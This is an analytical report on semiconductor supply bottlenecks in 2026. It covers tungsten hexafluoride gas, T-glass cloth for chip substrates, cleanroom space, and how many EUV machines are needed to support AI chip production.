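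## Tungsten hexafluoride: demand from new memory factories

Tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) is the gas that fabs use to deposit tungsten inside chips, and memory makers need more of it as they expand. In June 2026 its price in China was more than three times what it had been a year earlier, because demand was growing while China restricted exports of the tungsten powder used to make it. Memory makers appear to have paid more and kept expanding. Whether they can get enough gas in 2027 depends largely on two Japanese producers that rely on Chinese tungsten.

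### How the gas puts tungsten into a chip

The fab heats the wafer in a vacuum chamber and lets in WF6 and hydrogen. The hydrogen takes the fluorine, leaving tungsten (W) on the wafer:

WF6 + 3H2 → W + 6HF

The gas reaches the sides and bottoms of deep, narrow holes, whereas sputtered metal tends to block the opening before the hole is filled. Fabs therefore use the gas to fill contacts, the vertical plugs that connect transistors to the wiring above them. TrendForce's *Potential Supply Disruptions of Tungsten Hexafluoride from Japan* (2026) describes a second reaction, with silane, that produces tungsten silicide, another conductor.

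NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps data when the power is off, needs tungsten in every layer. Manufacturers stack alternating sheets of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, then cut slits through the stack and dissolve the nitride. WF6 then deposits tungsten in the gaps. These tungsten sheets are the word lines, which select the layer of memory cells to read or write.

If each word line were a 25 nm layer of tungsten covering a whole 300 mm wafer, it would weigh 0.034 grams. With no waste, 200 layers would take 6.8 grams of tungsten, or 11 grams of WF6, and 300 layers would take 16.5 grams of WF6. TrendForce's *Peric Special Gases Drives China’s Tungsten Gas Push Amid Memory Boom* (2026) cites a Chinese industry website's claim that gas use per wafer grows exponentially with the number of layers. More plausibly, it grows in proportion to the number of layers, or somewhat more slowly if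 makers also thin each layer.

Extra layers also store more data, so the WF6 needed per gigabyte stays roughly constant. A shortage would therefore limit growth in storage capacity more directly than growth in wafer starts.

Huxiu's *日本停产六氟化钨反转？* (2026) estimates that in 2026 Samsung needs 920 to 1,000 tonnes of WF6, SK hynix about 700 and Micron about 500. TSMC, which makes no flash, needs 900 to 1,000 tonnes, so making logic chips also takes a lot of WF6. Estimates of world demand range from 7,000 to 11,000 tonnes a year.

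### From tungsten powder to gas

Producers react high-purity tungsten powder with fluorine. Peric Special Gases, the largest Chinese producer, has used nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) instead since 2007:

W + 2NF3 → WF6 + N2

Producers then purify the gas. TrendForce reports that 5N purity is enough for 14 to 28 nm logic and flash with fewer than 64 layers, while logic below 7 nm and flash with more than 200 layers need at least 6N.

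WF6 is 62% tungsten by weight, so world output of about 8,500 tonnes contains 5,200 tonnes of the metal, less than a tenth of the roughly 80,000 tonnes mined each year. Most of the rest goes into cutting tools and other hard metal parts, and chipmakers can afford to pay more than toolmakers. But tungsten powder accounts for 60 to 70% of the cost of making WF6, so a rise in the powder's price affects gas producers far more than a rise in the price of WF6 affects chipmakers.

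The table gives the main producers' annual capacities, mostly from TrendForce. The figure for Central Glass is the two Japanese companies' combined capacity of 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes minus Kanto Denka's. Grandit's figure comes from Securities Times' *“六氟化钨”国产替代提速？* (2026).

| Producer | Country | Capacity (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Peric | China | 2,200 |
| SK Specialty | South Korea | 2,000 |
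| Kanto Denka | Japan | 1,400 |
| Foosung | South Korea | 900 |
| Central Glass | Japan | 600–800 |
| Grandit, in a joint venture with Central Glass | China | 600 |

Chinese producers have a combined capacity of about 4,500 tonnes, according to *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (Read, 2026). This is nearly half the world total, but not all of it can replace Japanese gas. In April, TrendForce's industry sources said that Chinese gas for 7 nm-class chips was still being validated. China also still imports some WF₆.

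China also exports little of what it makes. SMM's *Tungsten Hexafluoride Exports Declined 38.9% YoY, January-February 2026* (2026) puts exports in those two months at about 64 tonnes, a rate of less than 400 tonnes a year. Taiwan received about 30 tonnes, which at the same rate would meet less than a fifth of TSMC's annual needs.

### The squeeze of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 China began requiring export licences for several tungsten products. In January 2026 it tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan, as it did for gallium. From February to April, China exported no tungsten powder or tungsten carbide to Japan, according to Chinese customs data cited by TrendForce. Japan could still buy from other countries, and its total imports of the restricted tungsten products in April were about half the 2025 monthly average. *Targeted cut* (Heinlein, 2026) reports that Chinese supplies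 to South Korea continued.

Japan's NF3 supply was also disrupted in August 2025, when a fire at Kanto Denka's Shibukawa plant killed a worker and damaged one of its two NF3 production lines. Kanto Denka made 90% of Japan's NF3, and TrendForce cites a Japanese newspaper's concern that the fire would also disrupt WF6, which the company makes from NF3. WF6 supply was not disrupted on a large scale. Kanto Denka Kogyo's *2026年３月期 決算説明会* (2026), a results briefing, shows that in the year to March 2026 the company sold less NF3 but more WF6, and at higher prices. Japan now depends even more on Kanto Denka, because Mitsui Chemicals planned to stop making NF3 in March 2026. Gas Review's *Mitsui Chemicals withdraws from NF3 business* puts the capacity of Mitsui's plant at 1,000 tonnes a year.

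At the same time, memory makers' expansion was raising demand. Liang's *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* (2026) attributes the rapid price increase to demand from AI chips and flash, low stocks and little new supply in the short term. An industry source in SMM's *Popular electronic specialty gas products see daily price changes* (2026) said Chinese plants were running double shifts in June and still could not meet demand.

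The table shows Chinese prices, converted at the exchange rate in Ma (2026), *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* The customs figures and 5N prices come from Read, and prices for higher grades from Securities Times. The figures for April 2025, June 2025 and March 2026 are calculated from reported percentage changes.

| Date | Price ($ per kg) | Type of price |
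|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 117 | Customs average |
| March 2026 | 49 | Customs average |
| April 2026 | 150 | Customs average |
| June 2025 | About 77 | 5N |
| June 2026 | 247–267 | 5N |
| June 2026 | 325–443 | 6N |
| June 2026 | 487–532 | 7N, long-term contracts |

The 5N price rose 233% in a year, and Korean and Japanese suppliers raised their prices by 70 to 90% in early 2026. The customs average tripled in a month, but it is a poor measure of the market compared with the 5N price. If the average covers exports, the volumes are so small that a few shipments of a different grade could change it a lot.

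Higher tungsten prices account for part of the increase. Prices in Japan for the restricted tungsten materials have more than tripled. If powder makes up 65% of the cost of making WF6, a tripling of the powder price raises that cost by 0.65 × 200% = 130%. A similar rise in powder prices in China would explain a little over half of the increase in the 5N price. The gas shortage probably explains most of the rest.

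### The reported closures in Japan

In April, the Korean trade publication The Elec reported that Kanto Denka and Central Glass had warned the Korean chipmakers Samsung and DB HiTek of possible supply disruptions. By June, Chinese and English-language outlets were reporting that the two suppliers would permanently stop making WF6 on 1 July. Huxiu traced how the story had grown from a warning about possible cuts into a report of permanent closure. Some analysts accepted the stronger version. Heinlein wrote that the two companies were ceasing production, and Global Semi Research (2026) wrote in *Tungsten Hexafluoride* that China's controls had "wiped out" Japanese supply.

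Kanto Denka's forecasts contradict this. On 25 May the company predicted that its sales of specialty gases, which include WF6, would rise from ¥29.3 billion in April–September 2026 to ¥36.1 billion in the following six months. It expected profit on these gases to fall from ¥4.4 billion to ¥2.6 billion, partly because of tungsten costs. On 8 June it said that it could still obtain tungsten, including recycled metal and supplies from other countries, and did not expect to stop production.

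Less is known about Central Glass. In July, Ifeng repeated reports that the company was short of raw material and had stopped production. Quartr's *Central Glass (4044) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) shows strong growth in its electronic materials business but covers only April to June. Central Glass has a share in Grandit's 600-tonne plant in China, which has better access to tungsten.

### Finding tungsten outside China

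The two Japanese companies would need only about 1,300 tonnes of tungsten a year to run at full capacity. American exporters alone shipped 2,183 tonnes of tungsten scrap in the first half of 2026, with Japan, Germany and South Korea the largest buyers, according to Argus. Gas makers cannot use scrap until it has been refined into high-purity powder. The United States is also restricting scrap exports, although it lacks the capacity to process all of it domestically.

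New sources of tungsten are appearing, but toolmakers want them too. In February, Global Tungsten & Powders, whose Pennsylvania plant processes 10% of the world's tungsten, was turning to South Korea and Rwanda for supplies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pa. plant that helps make smartphones and bullets finds new suppliers*, 2026). In Japan, Sumitomo Electric plans a ¥15.9 billion plant that will raise its tungsten capacity by 50% (Caixin, *Sumitomo Electric to Boost Tungsten Output 50%, Reducing China Dependence*, 2026). Sumitomo uses tungsten for cutting tools, so the plant may help chipmakers mainly by reducing competition for other supplies.

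Toolmakers are also investing in recycling, as M Report's *Tool Manufacturers Strengthen Supply Chains as Tungsten Prices Surge* (2026) describes. This could free some metal for WF6. But China approved strict annual limits on tungsten mining in May, so its producers cannot simply mine more in response to high prices.

### How much growth the gas supply allows

The largest known addition to WF6 capacity is Peric's 1,000 tonnes a year, which Huxiu expects in 2027. It would raise world output by 12%, from about 8,500 tonnes a year to 9,500. Kanto Denka is also increasing production at a Chinese plant that makes WF6 and other gases, but does not give a tonnage for WF6.

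The amount of this supply available to memory makers depends on how much gas logic fabs use. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron use about 70% of the combined total for those three companies and TSMC. The table assumes that memory takes the same share of world supply, which is a rough estimate because Samsung also makes logic chips. It applies the growth formula with logic fabs' gas use growing by 6% a year, the baseline for all fabs, or 14% a year, the baseline for leading-edge fabs. It also assumes no recycling, no drawing on stocks and a full year of output from Peric's new capacity.

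| What happens to Japanese supply | World supply in 2027 (tonnes) | Memory's gas supply if logic's use grows 6% | If logic's use grows 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies keep producing | 9,500 | +14% | +11% |
| Central Glass stops | 8,800 | +2% | −1% |
| Both companies stop | 7,400 | −21% | −24% |

In the first case, memory makers could probably expand as planned. SEMI expects their 300 mm capacity to grow by only about 2% in 2027, so the gas used per wafer could also rise by 8 to 12%. Flash output, measured in storage, could grow by about 11 to 14%. If Central Glass stopped, there would at best be enough gas for roughly the planned number of wafers, with none left for taller stacks. If both companies stopped, memory makers would have to cut output unless they could take gas from logic fabs or find more elsewhere.

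Peric may not complete the expansion until late 2027, in which case most of the growth would come in 2028. New plants generally take 18 to 24 months to build and qualify, according to analysts whom Read cites. A project started in June 2026, when prices were surging, would therefore deliver usable gas between December 2027 and June 2028. A fab started in East Asia at the same time would not need large quantities of the gas until late 2028. A new supplier could take longer, since Huxiu puts qualification alone at 18 months or more.

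Despite high prices, not every producer plans to expand. Grandit said in June that it had no plans to add capacity and that its tungsten costs had risen. Peric's share price had risen nearly 500% since April, but the company said it had signed no new binding large or long-term orders. It moved to market-based pricing in July, according to DIGITIMES's *AI memory demand lifts WF6 prices* (2026). Higher prices help pay for new plants, but anyone building one risks renewed Japanese competition if China relaxes its export controls.

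Korean memory makers are in a better position than the world totals suggest. SK Specialty and Foosung can make 2,900 tonnes of the gas a year, well above the 1,620 to 1,700 tonnes that Samsung and SK hynix need. If Japanese deliveries stopped, the Korean gas companies could in principle supply both chipmakers by exporting less, provided Chinese tungsten kept arriving and the chipmakers had already qualified the gas. The export cuts would move much of the shortage to fabs in other countries.

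### Molybdenum as a substitute

Flash makers have begun to replace tungsten with molybdenum in some layers. Very thin tungsten wires have high resistance and need a barrier film to protect the surrounding material from fluorine. Molybdenum can work without the barrier, which leaves more room for metal.

Samsung has used molybdenum in flash since 2024, and SK hynix announced in June 2026 that its 375-layer flash would use it for part of the process. Samsung made the change before the 2026 price surge, so performance probably mattered more to its decision than WF6 supply.

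Huxiu estimates that this use will take about 30 tonnes of molybdenum by 2027. It compares that weight with world demand for WF6 and concludes that molybdenum will replace less than 0.4% of the gas. The comparison is misleading because molybdenum is about half as dense as tungsten, and WF6 is partly fluorine. If fabs waste the same share of each metal, 30 tonnes of molybdenum fills as much space as the tungsten from about 90 tonnes of WF6. That is about 1% of world output, still far too little to end a shortage.

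Molybdenum also cannot replace tungsten quickly on an existing line. The usual molybdenum compounds are solids that must be heated into a vapour, so the fab needs different deposition equipment as well as a new recipe. Qualification takes months even with the machines in place, so the change is easier to make with a new generation of flash, as SK hynix is doing. Wider use of molybdenum in flash could slow the growth of WF6 demand in the late 2020s, but Huxiu reports that it cannot yet replace tungsten in high-bandwidth memory or advanced logic.

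### Effects on chip production

There is no documented case of a memory maker cutting output or delaying a fab for lack of WF6, though customers could have mistaken a small loss of output for part of the general memory shortage of 2026. TrendForce warned in April that flash and DRAM production could fall sharply once stocks of Japanese gas ran out, which it expected around the middle of the year. After midyear, TSMC said that it expected no effect on its operations, and in September *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu (2026)) still described rapid expansion by memory makers in South Korea, the United States and China. The flash maker Kioxia also saw no immediate effect on production after the 2025 fire, because it had other suppliers and stocks of NF3 (Claims Journal (2025)).

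Chipmakers could easily afford the higher prices. Buying 8,500 tonnes a year at June's top 6N price would have cost them about $3.8 billion, or 0.7% of the value of chips sold in 2021. In February a Chinese government bulletin listed WF6 among the materials whose rising prices were supporting memory prices. The gas may have added slightly to memory makers' costs, but it is too small an expense to explain much of the increase in memory prices.

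## Glass cloth: a shortage in chip packaging

T-glass is a glass cloth that expands very little when heated. It goes into chip packages after the wafer has left the fab, so it is not a process material. A shortage still matters to fabs because chips can't be used until they are packaged, and a company that cannot package more chips has less reason to build another fab. T-glass has been scarce since about 2024. Companies that buy glass cloth told investors in August 2026 that they were still struggling with limited supplies and that their sales growth might slow. This is more direct evidence of lost output than exists for neon, helium or tungsten hexafluoride, but no fab is known to have started fewer wafers because of the T-glass shortage.

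### What the cloth does

A processor's contacts are too small and too close together to connect directly to a circuit board. Packaging companies therefore mount the chip on a substrate, a small board with many layers of wiring that spread the connections out. The core of the substrate is a laminate of glass cloth and resin with copper foil on both faces. Resin and copper expand much more than silicon when heated, and the stiff cloth limits their expansion.

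T-glass expands by about 2.8 parts per million per degree Celsius, which is close to silicon and half as much as ordinary electronic glass. If a package cools by 200 °C after soldering, a 50 mm width of ordinary glass shrinks by 56 micrometres, while the same width of T-glass shrinks by 28. The mismatch between ordinary glass and silicon can warp the substrate and crack the solder bumps under a processor, which are often less than 100 micrometres wide. For the same curvature, a substrate twice as wide bends four times as far out of flat.

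Large AI processors need T-glass most. According to TrendForce's *2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages* (2026), Nvidia's Rubin generation has much larger substrates with more layers than the previous generation. Bilal Hachemi, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, told Tom's Hardware that T-glass is not easy to replace in the core of these substrates. Smartphone chips also use T-glass, in thinner cloth.

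### Why one company makes nearly all of it

The Japanese company Nittobo makes about 90% of the world's T-glass. That share alone gives a concentration index of at least 8,100, higher than for silicon metal.

Nittobo melts a special glass, draws it into fine filaments, gathers them into yarn and weaves the yarn into very thin cloth. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) lists the barriers to competitors as the glass recipe, melting and drawing, ultra-thin weaving, and customer qualification.

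Furnaces probably take the longest to add. A glass furnace runs continuously for years, and its owner can enlarge it only during a scheduled rebuild. Nittobo announced plans for such an enlargement at one plant in December 2019. *What Does Nittobo Do?* (Sean, 2026) also identifies new yarn furnaces as the bottleneck. Weaving is easier to shift to another company. Nittobo's annual securities report, filed in June 2026, records a November 2025 contract under which the Taiwanese company Nan Ya weaves special glass cloth for it.

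Nittobo had the money to expand sooner. It held ¥62 billion in cash in March 2026, four times the cost of its main cloth project. But it had reason to be cautious, because an earlier expansion for 5G equipment had not brought the sales it expected, according to *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり* (小島, 2026), an article in the business magazine Toyo Keizai. In its securities report, Nittobo still warns investors that demand for this yarn and cloth can swing widely.

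Relying on one producer also exposes buyers to accidents. In July 2020, sparks from roof repairs started a fire at Fukushima No. 2, the cloth plant that Nittobo is now expanding. According to Nittobo's notice, firefighters put the fire out within eight hours and the flames damaged only the roof, but water got into some of the machines.

### The size of the shortage

T-glass ran short because demand grew faster than supply, whereas neon and helium ran short because supply fell. The value of Nittobo's electronic glass production rose 23.6% in the year to March 2026, partly because of higher prices and a shift to more expensive products.

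Nittobo does not quantify the gap in its filings. In November 2025, Taiwanese substrate makers expected T-glass supply to fall 10 to 20% short in 2026, according to Wang's *IC substrate shortage to persist in 2026*. Fusion Worldwide, a trader that sells scarce components, estimated a shortfall of more than 40% for high-end glass cloth in the second half of 2026, according to Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026), but that figure may include cloth other than T-glass. The substrate makers' estimate is more credible because they buy laminate made with the cloth, though buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need.

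### Who got the cloth

Nittobo sells to laminate makers, who sell to substrate makers, so it had no contact with chip companies until Nvidia approached it directly. TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026) cites a circuit-board executive who said Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for the year. Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for some of the cloth.

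AI processors sit on ABF substrates, named after the insulating film between their wiring layers. Many memory and phone chips sit on BT substrates, named after their resin. Both types can contain T-glass. In 2025, Goldman Sachs expected ABF substrates for AI customers to use so much T-glass that BT substrate makers would face a double-digit percentage shortage of it, according to TrendForce.

When some buyers are supplied first, a modest overall shortage can become a large one for the rest. For example, if AI chips made up half of T-glass demand (a hypothetical figure) and were fully supplied, a 15% shortfall in total supply would leave other buyers 30% short.

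### Prices

Nittobo raised its T-glass prices, but in August 2026 it said that it had largely completed the planned increases and intended no more unless energy costs stayed high. 中财网's *日东纺AI电子布量利双升 T布涨价在即* (2026) reports a broker's view from November that prices will rise further as new capacity opens. That view is more recent than the company's statement but is weaker evidence. Substrate prices also rose. Counterpoint Research expected increases of 3 to 5% a quarter in the first half of 2026, or 6 to 10% in total.

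Chipmakers could have paid far more for the glass. All the electronic glass Nittobo produced in the year to March 2026, including other types, was worth ¥61 billion (about $390 million), less than 0.1% of the value of chips sold in 2021. Nittobo apparently preferred stable prices that would strengthen its market position, so it rationed the cloth instead. Higher prices could have changed who received the cloth but could not have increased the supply much within a year.

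### Whether shipments were lost

The best evidence comes from the laminate makers. At results briefings in August 2026, executives at large Japanese producers said that limited supplies of glass cloth might slow their sales growth and that they were still struggling with the shortage. 小島 notes that they had given similar explanations since about 2024. The shortage very probably reduced their sales. Executives sometimes blame suppliers for disappointing sales, but several companies made the same complaint over more than two years, and Nittobo agrees that the cloth is scarce.

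The number of packaged chips lost worldwide is less certain. In their statements, the laminate makers don't say how many substrates or processors customers ordered but did not receive. The Taiwan Printed Circuit Association expected the substrate market to keep growing in 2026, to $19.5 billion, according to I-Connect007. But the association attributes the growth mainly to more complex products, so revenue could rise while the number of substrates stayed flat or fell. In April, TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) described the effects on AI servers as longer lead times and higher costs.

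Any lost output was probably mostly phone and memory chips, because AI companies had priority. Even where AI processors were late, more T-glass might not have helped, since packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory were also scarce. A chipmaker can also store finished wafers until substrates arrive, so a temporary shortage delays chips without wasting them.

### When new glass arrives

Nittobo's main cloth project is a ¥15 billion line at Fukushima, which it began in October 2025 and expects to complete in December 2026. The line could roughly triple output of cloth for leading-edge logic chips, but only if Nittobo devotes all the new capacity to that cloth and none to cloth for phone and memory chips. A supply plan that METI certified in August 2025 schedules the first deliveries for July 2027, seven months after completion, presumably to allow for trial production and qualification. The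 Japanese government will pay up to ¥2.4 billion of the ¥7.2 billion cost that the plan covers.

Total T-glass capacity will rise more slowly. In August, Nittobo expected it to triple between the year to March 2026 and the year to March 2029. The company has since added ¥20 billion of investment, which should bring capacity to 3.6 times the starting level by the year to March 2030 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). At that growth rate of 38% a year, the amount of T-glass per wafer could rise 21% a year even if leading-edge wafer capacity grows 14% a year, as SEMI forecast.

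Hisanobu Hayashi, Nittobo's president, said in August that even tripling capacity "will not be enough", which implies very fast growth in demand. If Nittobo met 85% of demand for its cloth at the start, tripling capacity would be enough to meet demand after three years of 37% annual growth. Nittobo has an interest in describing its product as scarce, but it backed the forecast with more investment three months later.

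Competitors could make up some of the shortfall. Taiwan Glass had qualified its T-glass with customers in Taiwan and abroad by October 2026, though its supply was also tight, according to a broker's report cited in 三立新聞網's *T-glass擴產追不上需求！「這大廠」明年EPS拚4.4元 法人喊目標價81元* (2026). Nan Ya and another Taiwanese company, Fulltech, are also preparing high-end cloth. DIGITIMES cautions that new capacity adds usable supply only once the producer has raised its yields and customers have approved the cloth. In Japan, Unitika reported record half-year operating profit of ¥7.9 billion as sales of film and glass cloth for AI servers and chips grew (日本時事新聞's *ユニチカ、通期純利益予想を110億円に上げ 中間期は過去最高益、AI向け素材伸びる* (2026)).

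Forecasters have pushed back the expected end of the shortage. In April 2026, TrendForce expected no relief until mid-2027. By June, Wang (2026) reported in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* that the shortage of low-expansion cloth would probably last through the end of 2027.

### Glass compared with packaging lines

The table compares planned lead times for glass with those for new substrate lines at Ibiden, a large Japanese substrate maker. The Taiwan dates come from TrendForce, and the Ibiden dates come from Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Capital Investment for High-Performance IC Package Substrates* (2026).

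| Project | Announced or decided | Planned output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nittobo, furnaces at existing Japanese plants | December 2019 | From autumn 2020 | About 10 months |
| Nittobo, special glass in Fukushima | March 2019 | Autumn 2020 | About 18 months |
| Nittobo, special glass in Taiwan | March 2019 | Autumn 2021 | About 30 months |
| Nittobo, cloth line in Fukushima | August 2025 | July 2027 | 23 months |
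| Nittobo, new furnaces in Taiwan | 2024 | Taiwan capacity doubled by March 2028 | 3 to 4 years |
| Ibiden, substrate lines | February 2026 | In stages from the year starting April 2027 | 14 to 25 months |

A substrate line and a cloth line take about the same time to build. New furnaces in Taiwan take longer, although some may start well before the whole expansion is complete. If substrate makers and Nittobo respond to the same surge in orders, the substrate makers could have new lines ready before there is enough glass to run them at full capacity.

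Glass production, however, is much cheaper to expand than substrate production. Ibiden plans to spend about ¥500 billion over three years, while Nittobo's Fukushima line and its latest addition cost ¥35 billion together, or 7% as much. *Semiconductors Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia and Tesla are funding substrate lines at Samsung Electro-Mechanics, and that manufacturers worry more about materials than about machines. Customers willing to pay for substrate lines could also finance Nittobo's furnaces, which would protect the company if sales fell short of its expectations again, as they did for 5G.

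New designs may eventually reduce the need for T-glass. Some companies are developing substrates with a solid glass core instead of the laminate, and SEMI (2026) projects that this market will grow from 2028. Nittobo plans a cloth for 2028 that expands about 30% less than T-glass.

The shortage threatens chip output in 2027 more than it threatens the construction of new fabs. A fab started in East Asia in mid-2026 will reach volume production in late 2028 at the earliest, and Nittobo expects to have almost three times its earlier capacity by then. TSMC announced its faster expansion in April 2026, when T-glass had already been scarce for about two years.

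## Materials compared with machines, cleanrooms and investment

In 2026 chipmakers were mainly short of cleanroom space because they had started too few fabs in the preceding years. EUV machines will probably be the next limit, perhaps as early as 2027. Many materials also became more expensive that year, and customers had to order some earlier, but there is no documented case of this delaying a fab. Materials could still hold back later expansion because chipmakers give their suppliers much less notice than they give ASML.

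### Cleanroom space, permits and labour

A cleanroom is the hall that houses a fab's machines. Fans and filters replace all its air every three seconds. A chipmaker cannot install new machines in a fab until its cleanroom is ready.

In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis blame a lack of cleanroom space for the shortage of TSMC's 3 nm wafers. All the main families of AI processor were moving to 3 nm in 2026, and TSMC had not built enough space to make them. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their rated capacity in the second half of the year, partly by doing some steps in other fabs, but thought it would still be unable to meet demand in full for two years.

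Memory makers had the same problem. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that these companies had built no new fabs for three or four years. Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips. Patel did not expect new memory fabs to make much difference until late 2027 or 2028.

Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines, gave a similar account in January. It expected the industry to spend $135 billion on chipmaking machines in 2026 and thought a shortage of cleanroom space was holding spending back, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. By the summer Lam had raised its forecast to just over $150 billion, according to StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The space limit was evidently somewhat flexible. Chipmakers can fit more machines into old buildings or replace old machines with better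 ones, although higher machine prices could also explain part of the increase.

Permits and labour affect how long a cleanroom takes to build, mostly outside East Asia. McKinsey's construction times imply that a European fab takes 8 to 22 months longer than an East Asian one. But the companies short of cleanroom space in 2026 included TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, which make most of their chips in East Asia, so American and European permits explain little of the shortage. Those permits have more effect on where companies build their next fabs.

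Labour could become a bigger problem in the United States, because fabs and data centres need many of the same trades. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI forecaster Romeo Dean, notes that a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas has a workforce of more than 5,000. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take 417,000 people. The country has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. The essay predicts that higher pay will attract enough workers for the next few years. Fab builders would then have to pay higher wages, and might face delays if experienced crews went to data centres.

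### How many AI chips an EUV machine can support

Dylan Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. His calculation starts with a data centre whose Nvidia Rubin processors draw one gigawatt. Making the chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 for DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so those wafers alone need 1.1 million exposures. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

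A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it can therefore make

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures

Making a gigawatt of chips takes 3.4 machines for a year (2,000,000 / 590,000), which Patel rounds to 3.5. These machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the whole data centre. As with a scarce gas, the price matters much less to the buyer than whether ASML can deliver.

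Patel counted 250 to 300 EUV machines already in use. He expected ASML to ship 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all of them made only AI chips, and each gigawatt a year required 3.5 machines, they could support 200 gigawatts a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt a week, which would use about a quarter of that capacity.

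ASML's plans have since grown. In July, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 standard EUV machines that year, planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass Patel's 2030 figure two years early. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told investors that the company could reach both numbers in its existing buildings (Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026)). In September, ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

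The table compares the two forecasts, assuming 275 machines at the start of 2026, no retirements, a steady rise in Patel's shipment figures between 2027 and 2030, and no further increase in ASML's output after 2028.

| End of year | Machines in use, Patel's forecast | Machines in use, ASML's plans | AI chips supported under ASML's plans, if the machines made nothing else (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
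| 2026 | 345 | 340 | 97 |
| 2027 | 425 | 425 | 121 |
| 2028 | 512 | 535 | 153 |
| 2030 | 705 | 755 | 216 |

The larger orders change the 2030 total by only 7%, because chipmakers keep their machines for many years. Better machines change it more. ASML estimates that the EUV machines it ships in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than those it ships in 2026, with only 30% more machines. Each 2027 machine would therefore be about 12% more productive (1.45 / 1.30 = 1.12), and upgrades also speed up old machines. Patel left these gains out for simplicity, so 200 gigawatts is probably too low a ceiling.

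Under ASML's plans, the number of EUV machines in use grows by about 25% a year in 2027 and 2028, well above the 14% annual growth in leading-edge capacity that SEMI forecast in 2025. Yet ASML now expects demand to exceed its supply in both years, and some customers are asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, as Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports. Chipmakers must be planning to expand faster than SEMI forecast, to use more EUV exposures per wafer, or both. Memory makers, for example, are replacing several deep ultraviolet exposures with a single EUV one.

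ASML's announcement suggests that machines could become scarce about a year earlier than Patel expected, unless customers are ordering more than they can use. Cleanrooms and machines could also both be limits in 2027, with some chipmakers waiting for a building and others for ASML's machines.

ASML cannot easily speed up further, because its suppliers have to expand too. Patel estimates that each machine has about 18 mirrors and lenses. The German company Zeiss is ASML's main optics supplier. It and its partners would have to make about 2,000 mirrors and lenses a year for 110 machines, up from 1,200 in 2026. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and new staff need long training.

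Other machines seem less likely to limit how fast fabs are built. Applied Materials and Lam are expanding, and Patel considers their supply chains simpler than ASML's. Immersion machines, the most advanced type of deep ultraviolet equipment, are a possible exception. EUV machines pattern about 20 of the roughly 70 patterned layers on a 3 nm wafer, and deep ultraviolet machines pattern the rest. ASML expected to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, no more than in 2025, before raising output by 30% in 2027.

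### Why chipmakers had built so little

The cleanroom shortage resulted largely from cautious investment. Chiam and colleagues date the start of the AI build-out to late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. A fab takes more than two years to build, so chipmakers would have had to start by early 2024 to have more space in 2026.

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes a "fab CapEx overhang", meaning that AI companies could afford far more fabs than chipmakers are building. According to the essay, TSMC invested $150 billion over the five years to 2025, and Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for the last three years of that investment.

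Memory makers had better reasons for caution. They lost money in 2023, and Patel says their market did not become very profitable until 2025. By his account, AI's growing need for memory took about a year to affect prices, and the companies took another three to six months to start building. Construction adds two years, so the response takes more than three years in total.

This is easier to call a mistake in hindsight. A memory maker that started a large fab in 2023 would have borrowed during a slump to meet demand that few of its customers had confirmed. Still, the delay means extra spending in 2026 cannot relieve the shortage before about 2028.

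Chipmakers have since become much less cautious. ASML expected its sales to memory makers to grow by more than 75% in 2026, and told investors that chipmakers were signing long-term agreements with their own customers. But Patel argues that caution increases with distance from the AI companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic ask for a certain number of chips, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and some companies further up the supply chain prepare for half as many. His example is ASML and its suppliers, but the same reasoning applies to companies that make wafers, gases and glass.

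### Packaging and memory

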